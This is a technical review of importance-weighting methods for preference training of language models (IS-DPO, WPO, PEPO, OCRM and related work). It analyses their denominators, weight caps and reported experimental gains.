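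The table shows the effect of replacing the true source with a different distribution in the denominator in the three-response example. The data still come from the true source, which produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The target probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last column gives each response's share of the total weight.

| Denominator used | Weights for A, B and C | Mean weight | ESS | Share for A, B and C |
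|---|---|---|---|---|
| True source | 0.4, 1, 2.5 | 1 | 61% | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| Reference equal to the target | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Reference with 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.8, 1, 1.11 | 0.92 | 98% | 43%, 33%, 24% |
| Model fitted to winning responses | 0.27, 3.33, 3.13 | 1.76 | 58% | 8%, 57%, 36% |

The second row shows the start of ordinary DPO training, when the model equals its reference. Every weight is 1, so the mean weight and the ESS are perfect, but nothing is corrected. In the third row, the model has moved slightly away from the reference. The weights now measure that movement and give almost no information about the model's distance from the source. The self-normalised pair loss is 0.56, barely above the unweighted 0.54 and well below the true 0.72.

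No pair weight in the third row exceeds 1.24, so a cap of 2 changes none of them and the truncation bias is zero. Neither the ESS nor Pareto k-hat, which measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is, can detect the problem. Both are computed from the ratios alone, so they have the same values whichever model generated the data. Raising the cap or adding data doesn't remove this error.

Small errors in the denominator also compound across tokens. If the estimated source probability is 1% too low at every token, the weight of a 400-token response is more than 50 times too large. Self-normalisation cancels this error between responses of the same length, but not between short and long ones.

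### Recording or modelling the source

The simplest remedy is to save each response's log-probability when it is generated, calculated under the distribution actually sampled from, including any temperature setting or restriction to likely tokens. The reward-model correction of Ackermann and colleagues needs these probabilities. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, saved them for about 16,000 pairs from four Qwen models. Their method uses them in a score for each response rather than in an importance weight. When the source is unknown or splits text into different tokens, they substitute a probability of 1. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, this lowered Qwen3-4B's length-controlled win rate from 55.1% to 51.7%, still far above DPO's 32.9%. On mathematics, it made little consistent difference.

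That result does not carry over to importance weights. With a denominator of 1, the weight of a response is its probability under the target. If the target gives each token a probability of about one half, every extra token roughly halves the weight. LUFFY, a reinforcement learning method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), sets the denominator to 1 separately for each token, which prevents the shrinkage from compounding. *WPO* relies on a related assumption, that the source is uniform.

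Saved probabilities may also be insufficient if developers select responses after generating them. For their mathematics data, Kim and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. The saved probability is then the chance that the source writes a given answer. The chance that the answer ends up in a pair differs from this by a factor that depends on how hard the problem is for the source.

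When several known models wrote the data, the average of their probabilities for a response can serve as the denominator of its importance weight. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, prove that the resulting estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than when each response's target probability is divided by its probability under its own source. Only the mixture has to cover the target. In their small example, with one sample from a source that resembles the target and one from a source that doesn't, the variance is 64.3 with separate denominators and, by their formula, 12.4 with the average. Discarding the dissimilar source lowers it to 4.3, so averaging isn't always the best use of the data. The method also requires every response's probability under every source, which is usually unavailable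 for proprietary models. For preference pairs, the mixture has to reflect how the responses were paired. If two different models always write the two responses, the probability of a pair is not the product of two averages.

In *RL-PLUS*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replace an unknown source with a guess, an equal mixture of the previous version of the model in training and a uniform distribution. They prove that this minimises the expected squared error if the source is equally likely to be either of the two. That assumption fails for data from a stronger model, which come from neither. Their weight for a token is $2\pi/(\hat\mu+\pi_{\text{old}})$, where $\hat\mu$ is the guess and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the previous version. The weights are stable because they contain little information about the source. If the model has barely changed and a token is much more likely under $\pi_{\text{old}}$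 than under the uniform distribution, its weight is about 4/3, whatever the source.

### Estimating the source from the responses

A classifier can estimate the ratio without either model's probabilities. Developers sample new responses from the target, mix them with those in the dataset and train the classifier to tell the two apart. If it gives a response a probability $d(y)$ of coming from the target, and both groups are equally large, then

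$$w(y) = \frac{d(y)}{1-d(y)}.$$

For C in the three-response example, $d$ is $0.5/(0.5+0.2)=0.71$, which gives the correct weight of 2.5. The new responses don't need preference labels, but both groups need the same mix of prompts. Otherwise, the ratio will also include the difference between their prompts.

The estimate is least reliable where the weights are large. A classifier that is 99% sure gives a weight of 99, and one that is 99.9% sure gives 999. If the groups hardly overlap, a flexible classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and the data no longer determine how confident it should be. Chen and colleagues warn that such a method still returns a number outside the region the data cover, but only by extrapolating. One option is to estimate a chain of easier ratios through intermediate distributions and multiply them, which also multiplies their errors. The relative weights of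 Yamada and colleagues avoid very large ratios by changing the target.

Another approach is to fine-tune a language model on the dataset and use its probabilities as the denominator. If the model is fitted only to the preferred responses, like the reference model of Rafailov and colleagues, it learns the distribution of the winners instead of the source. In the example, A makes up 75% of the winners, C 16% and B 9%. As a result, B, which the judges like least, gets 57% of the weight when it should get 30% (last row of the table). The ESS is 58%, close to the correct 61%, so it gives little sign of the error. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, fine-tune on both responses, which recovers the source if the data are plentiful and the model is flexible enough.

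Xu and colleagues also reduce the error caused by a poor estimate of the source. They first predict the target's win rate with a preference model, then use importance weights only to correct the prediction errors seen in the data. The remaining bias is roughly the product of the relative error in the estimated source and the error in the preference model, so it disappears if either is right. In a test on film reviews, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, the source with an untuned model, or both. The error shrank with more data when one of the two was correct, but barely improved beyond 800 samples when both were wrong.

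The proof still requires bounded ratios, and the training procedure clips them. Clipping does less harm here than in plain reweighting because it affects only the part of the preferences that the preference model predicted wrongly. For behaviours missing from the data, the data can't reveal the model's errors, so the estimate depends entirely on the model.

### DPO without the data distribution

Barla and colleagues avoid the denominator. Their method, PEPO, is meant to stop over-optimization, in which DPO's loss keeps improving while the model's responses get worse. With limited data, some poor responses look good by chance, especially those the source rarely produced, and DPO treats the estimates of their quality as certain.

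PEPO splits the preference data into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-style model $\tilde\pi^\ell$ on each. A small shift in the loss makes the models more cautious about comparisons with few examples. The combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\ \tilde\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)},$$

where $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the models on a common scale, using responses from the parts that model $\ell$ did not train on. A response is likely only if all the models find it likely, so disagreement takes the place of knowledge about the source.

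The argument has three steps. With enough models, the lowest of their reward estimates is very probably no higher than the true reward, measured relative to the source's average response. The policy may then undervalue a good response but won't be drawn to a bad one by an inflated estimate. How far it falls short of some other policy $\pi^*$ therefore depends only on errors about responses that $\pi^*$ would write, and these errors shrink as the source supplies more examples of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\pi^*$,

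$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{out}})\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),\qquad C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $J_\beta$ is the average reward minus DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, $N$ is the number of pairs, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and slower-growing factors. A second bound shrinks like $1/N$ but grows larger as $\beta$ falls.

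$C^*$ is the mean squared importance weight of $\pi^*$, so a policy for which reweighting would give an ESS of 10% has a $C^*$ of 10. The method does not require calculating it. The corresponding bound for DPO uses the largest value over all policies. In the three-response example, $C^*$ is 1.63 for the target, while the largest value is 5, for a policy that always writes C. If the source wrote some response once in a million times, the largest value would be at least a million, even if no sensible policy used that response. For a policy that relies on behaviours the source cannot produce, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

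The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which the learner treats every prompt and every whole response separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is not numerically useful for a language model. The theorem also requires 19 models with one prompt, three responses and $\delta=0.05$, but two or three worked best in most of the experiments. Those experiments mainly combined the models token by token, which is faster than sampling exactly from $\pi_{\text{out}}$ but only approximates it. Barla and colleagues name an extension beyond the tabular case as the main open problem.

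In training on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off. With each method at its best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for a Llama 8B model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. The next-best method, $\chi^2$PO, whose guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the data, reached 70.7% and 82.8%. DPO with an added fine-tuning term on the chosen responses reached 69.7% and 72.4%. Its guarantee requires the data to cover a known policy well, and using the chosen responses as that policy amounts to assuming that the source is known. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's lead narrows when the reference model did generate the data.

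## What happened when DPO was trained with capped weights?

Nguyen and colleagues address the same over-optimization as PEPO, but they keep the denominator that PEPO avoids. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a truncated pair weight and treats the reference model as the source of the data. In their experiments it beat plain DPO, most clearly when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. The gain probably came mostly from ignoring pairs that the model had moved away from, and much less from making old data resemble new data.

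### Why DPO's penalty weakens away from the reference model

Let $\Delta = h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. It is zero when training starts, and near zero the DPO loss of a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\;\approx\;0.693-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards a wider gap in the winner's favour. The last term penalises a wide gap in either direction, and Nguyen and colleagues treat it as DPO's substitute for the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning.

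The two penalties agree if the model in training writes both responses. The gradient of $\Delta^2/2$ is then, on average, twice the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. (The theorem in the paper leaves out the factor of 2, which only affects the penalty's strength.) They stop agreeing once a fixed source $\mu$ supplies the responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\nabla\tfrac12\Delta^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(h_\theta(y)-\bar h)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

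Here $\bar h$ is the average of $h_\theta$ over the source's responses. A descent step lowers the probability of responses whose log-ratio is above that average and raises the probability of those below it. Each response is weighted by how often the source produced it, even if the current model rarely does.

Nguyen and colleagues split the right-hand side into two terms and argue that the second pushes down every recorded response, which moves probability to responses nobody has judged. But the first term contains an upward push that offsets this on average, since the factors $h_\theta(y)-\bar h$ average zero. The penalty's weakness is instead that it does nothing to stop both responses in a pair from becoming, say, ten times less likely, because $\Delta$ stays the same.

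A choice among four actions illustrates the mismatch between DPO's penalty and the KL penalty. The reference model picks the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The best policy for each $\beta$ has a known formula. Cosine similarity measures whether DPO's penalty pushes that policy in the same direction as the KL penalty would, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If each action has its own adjustable score, the similarity is 0.91 for $\beta=1$, 0.25 for $\beta=0.3$ and −0.04 for $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the best action has 97% of the probability. The KL penalty would shift some of it to the second-best action, while DPO's penalty lowers the probability of both.

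Exact pair weights restore a similarity of 1 at every $\beta$. Capping the weights at $e$ (about 2.7) reduces the similarity very little here. It is still 0.99 at $\beta=0.3$, and at the other two values of $\beta$ no pair of different actions has a weight above the cap. But with only four actions, the data include every pair typical of the new policy, which is not true of language.

### The weighted loss and its cap

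The IS-DPO loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\min(W,c)\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],$$

where $W$ is the pair weight with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\mu$. Without the cap, the average of this weighted loss equals the loss of online DPO, in which the current model writes new pairs and a judge labels them at every step. This theorem is the usual importance-sampling identity applied to pairs. It assumes that the reference model wrote the data and that both models can write the same responses. It doesn't cover the capped loss that the experiments use.

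The preprint gives the cap as $\max(W,\epsilon)$, which is almost certainly a misprint for $\min(W,\epsilon)$. As printed, this is a floor, which raises every weight below $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and leaves large weights unlimited. The text around the formula describes an upper limit, as does the abstract of the version that Nguyen and colleagues published at NeurIPS. A floor would also contradict their results. They report that the ratios fall during training and that $\epsilon=e$ worked best. With a floor at $e$, any pair whose weight fell would keep a weight of exactly $e$, and the method would become ordinary DPO with a larger loss.

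The preprint also does not state whether gradients pass through the weights. If they did, the downward push on both responses would initially be about 140 times as strong as the DPO push at $\beta=0.01$. A model trained that way would be unlikely to do well, so the code probably treats the weights as constants.

### Summaries judged by a gold reward model

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Nguyen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example summaries and on chosen chat responses. They then trained a larger "gold" reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to stand in for human judges. It agreed with held-out human preferences 75.2% of the time. The gold model was used both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the results, so the experiment measures how well each method learns a known set of preferences that stays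 the same between training and testing.

The comparison included plain DPO, DPO with an added fine-tuning term (RPO), DPO with a length penalty, and $\chi^2$PO. Each method ran for two passes over the data with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. For the final test, each model wrote two summaries for each of 512 posts, and the gold model compared them with the chosen summaries in the dataset.

At $\beta=0.01$, every method except IS-DPO and $\chi^2$PO over-optimised. Their win rates peaked after 30–40% of the data, then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, and its square-root KL divergence settled at about 5.5. At $\beta=0.1$, however, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods did, and had a better win rate. Averaged over three random seeds, IS-DPO had the highest win rate at each penalty strength $\beta$.

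The cap sweep, also run with three seeds, reached its highest win rate, about 92%, at $\log c = 1$, a cap of $e$. The model trained with that cap also moved furthest from the reference model. Lower caps produced smaller changes in the model and lower win rates. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a cap set too high would let a few pairs dominate the update.

The best cap may not carry over to data with longer responses. Reddit summaries are short, and Nguyen and colleagues cut texts off at 640 tokens. In the lognormal model, the same cap removes much more of the weight when responses are longer.

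### Smaller gains on chat

For the chat experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) and on UltraFeedback, with one pass over the data and $\beta=0.05$. The table gives win rates in per cent, except for MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10. The HH columns compare each model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses, and the last two columns give the UltraFeedback-trained models' results on two chat benchmarks.

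| Method | HH, reward model as judge | HH, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| $\chi^2$PO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The HH result is the stronger one because both judges favour IS-DPO over DPO by about 3 points. Their agreement is somewhat informative, since they disagree completely about the length penalty. But the GPT-4 comparison, which actually used the smaller GPT-4o mini, had 256 prompts, so the gap is about seven prompts. The standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9 points reflect differences between training runs but not the choice of prompts.

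The benchmark differences are too small to rank the methods. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so IS-DPO's lead over DPO and its deficit to $\chi^2$PO each amount to about four prompts. On MT-Bench, *WPO* reports that GPT-4's average score for identical outputs can vary by up to 0.1 between gradings, which is twice the gap between IS-DPO and DPO.

Other models wrote the responses in both chat datasets, so the theorem doesn't apply to either dataset. For HH, the reference model had been fine-tuned on the winning responses, which makes it a poor estimate of the source. Any gains IS-DPO made there came with the wrong denominator in its importance weights.

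### Does the weighting correct the data or drop stale pairs?

Nguyen and colleagues offer their own explanation. The average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the training data fell steadily, so more and more pairs had weights near zero and dropped out of the updates. They compare this to early stopping, except that nobody has to choose the stopping point on a validation set. They think importance sampling is useful here partly because it fails to account for what the current model writes outside the data, and so doesn't train the model on regions where there are no labels.

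The size of the KL divergence supports this account over the official one. If its square root is 5.5, the divergence is about 30 for one response and 60 for a pair. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, exact reweighting at that divergence would need around $e^{60}$, or $10^{26}$, pairs. With 100,000 pairs, it would start to fail when the square root reached about 2.4. So by the time IS-DPO settles, the dataset contains practically no pairs typical of the current model, and no choice of cap could make it resemble fresh data. The average ratio falls because of the same gap in the data.

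Dropping pairs helps more when $\beta$ is small. In DPO, the push from a pair weakens as the model ranks it more confidently, but at $\beta=0.01$ a predicted preference of 88% requires a gap $\Delta$ of 200. If the winner has become $e^{20}$ times less likely than under the reference model and the loser $e^{40}$ times, the gap is only 20. DPO then still pushes with 90% of its initial strength, although the model almost never writes either response. IS-DPO ignores the pair because its weight is $e^{-60}$. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's push weakens by the same amount at a gap one tenth as large, so the weights make less difference.

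Small weights could help either by selecting which pairs still influence training or by shrinking all the updates. The second effect is less certain because Nguyen and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If all the weights fall slowly by the same factor, the updates stay about as large as before. A general slowdown also doesn't fit well with the results at $\beta=0.1$, where IS-DPO moved further than the competing methods. Selection seems the more likely explanation, but the published comparisons don't isolate its effect.

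Three changes to the training would distinguish between the possible explanations for IS-DPO's advantage over DPO. The table shows how each change should affect that advantage if one explanation accounts for all of it.

| Change | Weights correct the distribution | Weights drop stale pairs | Weights slow all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights among the pairs in each batch | disappears | disappears | remains |
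| Divide the weights by their batch mean | remains | remains | disappears |
| Lower the cap from $e$ to 1 | shrinks | remains | remains |

Shuffling the weights keeps their overall size but breaks their connection to particular pairs. Lowering the cap to 1 prevents any pair from counting for more than it does in DPO, so any remaining benefit must come from reducing weights. Small batches would make the second test slightly less conclusive, because a batch of only stale pairs would regain full influence.

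The summarisation task also permits a more direct test, because the gold model can easily label new pairs. At several points in training, one could have the current model write new pairs, compute the average DPO gradient on them, and measure how closely the weighted and unweighted gradients from the old data align with it. If truncated weights correct the distribution, the weighted gradient should be clearly closer. A comparison with plain DPO stopped at its best checkpoint would then show whether the weights do more than remove the need for early stopping.

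### WPO weights pairs without a denominator

An earlier method, WPO, weights each recorded pair by $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, the product of the current model's probabilities for the two responses. Computing this weight requires neither the source's probabilities nor a reference model. *WPO* justifies it with a thought experiment in which the current model generates endless pairs and only those in the dataset are kept, with their recorded judgments. Each recorded pair would then appear in proportion to that product.

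In practice the product is tiny and varies enormously, so WPO takes the average log-probability per token instead of the sum:

$$w(y)=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

This weight is the $T$-th root of the response's probability, which compresses the differences between responses. If the current model is a million times more likely to write one 100-token response than another, the first gets only 15% more weight. The weight can't exceed 1, so it needs no cap.

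Where many continuations are reasonable, even the model's own text has low token probabilities and would lose weight for that reason alone. The default version of WPO therefore divides each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the model. If ten words are equally likely, each has probability 0.1, the sum of squares is also 0.1, and the adjusted value is 1. If the model gives one word 0.9 and another 0.1, the adjusted values are 1.10 and 0.12. On Mistral-7B, DPO scored 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2, while WPO scored 22.0% without this adjustment and 24.4% with it, so the adjustment accounted for 2.4 of the 3.8 points gained.

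The next table gives more AlpacaEval results. They are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for response length and averaged over five training runs. In the mixed data, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth.

| Model | Training data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback, written by other models | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Mistral-7B | mixed | 37.9 | 42.0 |
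| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, written by other models | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | mixed | 44.2 | 45.8 |

If the gain came from correcting a mismatch, it should shrink when the starting model writes most of the responses. The gain fell from 5.6 points to 1.6 for Llama but did not shrink for Mistral. Changing the data helped far more than changing the weights, although the mixed data also had new labels from GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of loss mattered about as much as the weights. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, reached 25.0% on Mistral without weights and 29.4% with them.

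WPO multiplies by the target's probability but never divides by the source's, so its weights are proportional to importance weights only if the source was equally likely to write every response. The thought experiment doesn't solve this problem, because the source determines which judgments are in the table. Responses that the source writes often have many entries, and WPO weights each entry by the current model's probability. On average, a response's share is therefore proportional to $\mu\pi$ instead of $\pi$. In the three-response example, A, B and C get 34%, 31% and 34%, whereas the target would give them 20%, 30% and 50%. Taking the $T$-th root moves the shares further from the target.

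WPO has one advantage over IS-DPO when another model generated the data. From the first training step, WPO gives less weight to responses that the model being trained is unlikely to produce, whereas IS-DPO starts by giving every pair a weight of 1.

An ablation in *WPO* gives further reason to doubt that the gains come from distribution correction. Weighting each pair by its losing response alone worked about as well as the full method. Weighting by the winning response alone did worse than the full method in every setting, and worse than unweighted DPO in most. Correcting a distribution mismatch should require both weights. The result makes more sense if DPO's main harm comes from pushing down responses the model already rarely generates, which teaches it little and shifts probability unpredictably. Both WPO and IS-DPO push down such responses less.

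### A case where fading weights did not help

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tested WPO on models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. They used recordings of human speakers as the winners and the model's own output as the losers. They measured the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the generated speech. Before preference training, the CosyVoice model's rate was 3.87%.

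DPO and WPO both raised the error rate. At $\beta=0.1$, it was 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. At the weaker penalty, $\beta=0.01$, it was 29.78% after DPO and 25.57% after WPO, and on a second test set 63.02% and 49.08%. WPO thus did less damage than DPO at the weaker penalty, but the damage was still large. Two methods that treat the scores of winners and losers separately, APO-zero and NCA, stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings. These are single results without error bars, but the difference between 4% and 25% is large enough that error bars are hardly needed.

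WPO has little to correct in this setup. Its ablation found that the rejected responses matter most, and here those came from the starting model. The unusual responses were the preferred ones, and no recording in the evaluation became more likely under either method.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether small weights reliably stop training before it does damage. After WPO training at $\beta=0.01$, the log-probability of the starting model's outputs had fallen by 8.4 per token on average. If the losers in the training data fell by a similar amount, WPO's weights for them, before the adjustment for uncertainty, shrank by a factor of more than 4,000, yet the speech still deteriorated. Perhaps the weights fell too late, or the optimiser made up for their smaller size. IS-DPO's weights are computed without the $T$-th root and fall much faster, so they might have stopped the training sooner,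 but Vu and colleagues did not test that method.

### Importance weights with other targets

In some variants of DPO, importance sampling means a different correction. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *TIS-DPO*, weight individual tokens. They argue that because DPO treats a response as a single unit, it would work best on data where every token in a response had the same expected reward. Real responses mix decisive tokens with filler. Their weights correct for the difference between the real data and this ideal dataset, which doesn't depend on the current model's distribution. If the current model had written all the data itself, the weights in IS-DPO would all be 1, but those in TIS-DPO would still differ from token to token.

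In TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues estimate the unobserved reward of each token by comparing two models, one inclined towards good responses and one towards bad. A token presumably matters if the first model assigns it a much higher probability than the second does. The results depend heavily on how the two models are built. With LLaMA2-7B, a safety classifier classified 74.4% of responses as safe after plain DPO. The figure rose to 96.7% when the weights came from two models trained with DPO, one of them on reversed preferences, but only to 75.9% when they came from prompting a single model in two ways. Capping these weights limits how much a single token can count, but does not address the mismatch between an old dataset and a new model. *GAW-PO* (2026) accordingly groups TIS-DPO with other token-weighting methods in its comparisons.

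The target distribution can also be the conditions in which people will use the model. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew et al., 2025) weights the DPO loss for cases where prompts, responses or preferences at deployment differ from those in the training data. The ratio then keeps the prompt and label probabilities, which cancel in the pair weight of IS-DPO. Truncating this weight may therefore cap the influence of a new group of users as well as a new kind of response.

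## What happened when a reward model was retrained with flattened weights?

The weights in IS-DPO usually had the wrong denominator, and WPO's had none. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own preference data, so they knew the source probability of every response. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), uses the weights to retrain a separate reward model as the language model changes. It clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at summarising Reddit posts. But flattening left the weights almost equal, so most of the gain probably came from other parts of the method.

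### Why an old reward model misleads a changed policy

A reward model that cannot match the judges everywhere is fitted to the source's responses, however many pairs it is trained on. Once the policy has moved, the fitted parameters are therefore an inconsistent estimate of $\theta^*$, the best parameters for the current policy's pairs. The policy gradient depends on the rewards, so the error carries over to it, and reinforcement learning can settle on the wrong policy however long it runs.

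Multiplying each pair's loss by its exact weight makes training aim for $\theta^*$ instead. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted pairs, and let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs from the current policy $\pi$. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta^*)\ \le\ W_{\max}\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

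Here $W_{\max}$ is the largest possible pair weight and $C$ is the largest possible loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random noise, and for typical models it shrinks as $N$ grows. The proof starts from the standard bound for unweighted training and uses the fact that a weight of at most $W_{\max}$ makes a pair's loss at most $W_{\max}$ times as large and as steep. If $\mathfrak{R}_N$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, keeping the bound constant requires $W_{\max}^2$ times as many pairs.

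For the 278,496 pairs in the summarisation experiments and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is $0.0051\,W_{\max}C$. The difference on the left can never exceed $C$, so the bound is uninformative once the largest weight exceeds about 194. The rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis is less pessimistic, but even by that rule this many pairs are enough for exact reweighting only up to a KL divergence of about 6 per response, and the policies in these experiments went well past 20.

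Some flattening was therefore unavoidable. The theorem does not cover flattened weights, though, because they make training aim for parameters other than $\theta^*$.

### The retraining loop

OCRM works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example responses, sample two responses per prompt from it, and have a judge label the pairs.
2. Train a reward model on these pairs with equal weights.
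3. Train the language model with PPO for 100,000 responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the round.
4. Compute the new model's probability for every response in the original dataset, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with the resulting weights.
5. Make the current model the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's optimiser and its value function (a network that predicts the expected reward), and return to step 3.

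The loop never collects new pairs or labels. The KL reference moves because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. On eight A100 GPUs, each retraining took 52 minutes, including ten for the weights. Three rounds took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for plain PPO.

Retraining more often than every 100,000 responses keeps the weights more current, but it gave worse final results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

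### Summaries, chat and a different judge

As in the IS-DPO experiments, a larger "gold" reward model, here with 8 billion parameters, labelled the training pairs and scored the final models. The trained reward models were usually the same size as the language model, so they probably could not copy the gold model perfectly. The table shows the percentage of each method's responses that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference responses. Two rounds means one retraining, and three rounds means two.

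| Task and model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

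Only the first row has three random seeds, each with its own starting model and dataset. The 10.7-point gain over PPO is several times the spread between seeds, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.2-point gain from the third round could be due to chance. PPO and three-round OCRM both trained on 300,000 responses, so longer training does not explain OCRM's advantage.

The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a weak baseline. PPO did worse on that model than on the smaller Pythia 1B, and Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned its KL penalty for the 2.8B model. The 6.9B row uses GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value function. The chat results are weak evidence because the gains are only 2 to 4 points and come from single runs. WPO beat DPO in only three of the six settings, by at most 3.3 points.

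The result on TL;DR was similar when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labels and evaluation. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, while OCRM won 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. This makes it less likely that OCRM's advantage came only from a quirk of the gold model.

More rounds raised the win rate, but the gains levelled off. In a single run with the gold model, the win rate rose to 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested a different procedure and found a similar levelling-off after about three rounds, while the reward models kept getting closer to the gold model.

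### An exponent of 0.001 leaves the weights almost equal

The language-model experiments combined flattening with relative weights. In the notation used earlier for relative weights, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the weight of a pair was

$$\left(\frac{W}{0.1\,W+0.9}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction cannot exceed 10, so the final weight cannot exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023. The table compares this with flattening alone at two exponents.

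| Log of the exact pair weight | OCRM's weight | Exponent 0.001 alone | Exponent 0.03 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 1.11 | 20 |

A log weight of −100 means that the current policy is about $10^{43}$ times less likely than the source to write the two responses. For a pair of 106-token responses, this happens when the policy's token probabilities are typically 38% lower than the source's. OCRM still gives such a pair 90% of the weight of a pair whose probability has not changed. This ratio is about 1.1 to 1, while Byrd and Lipton tested ratios of up to 256 to 1. Even early in training, when weights matter most, such a small difference is unlikely to have much effect.

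For single responses, flattening the weights with an exponent $\eta$ makes the target distribution proportional to $\mu^{1-\eta}\pi^{\eta}$. With $\eta=0.001$, a response that the current policy writes $e^{50}$ times as often as the source counts only 5% more than it would without weights, so the reward model is still fitted almost entirely to the source's responses.

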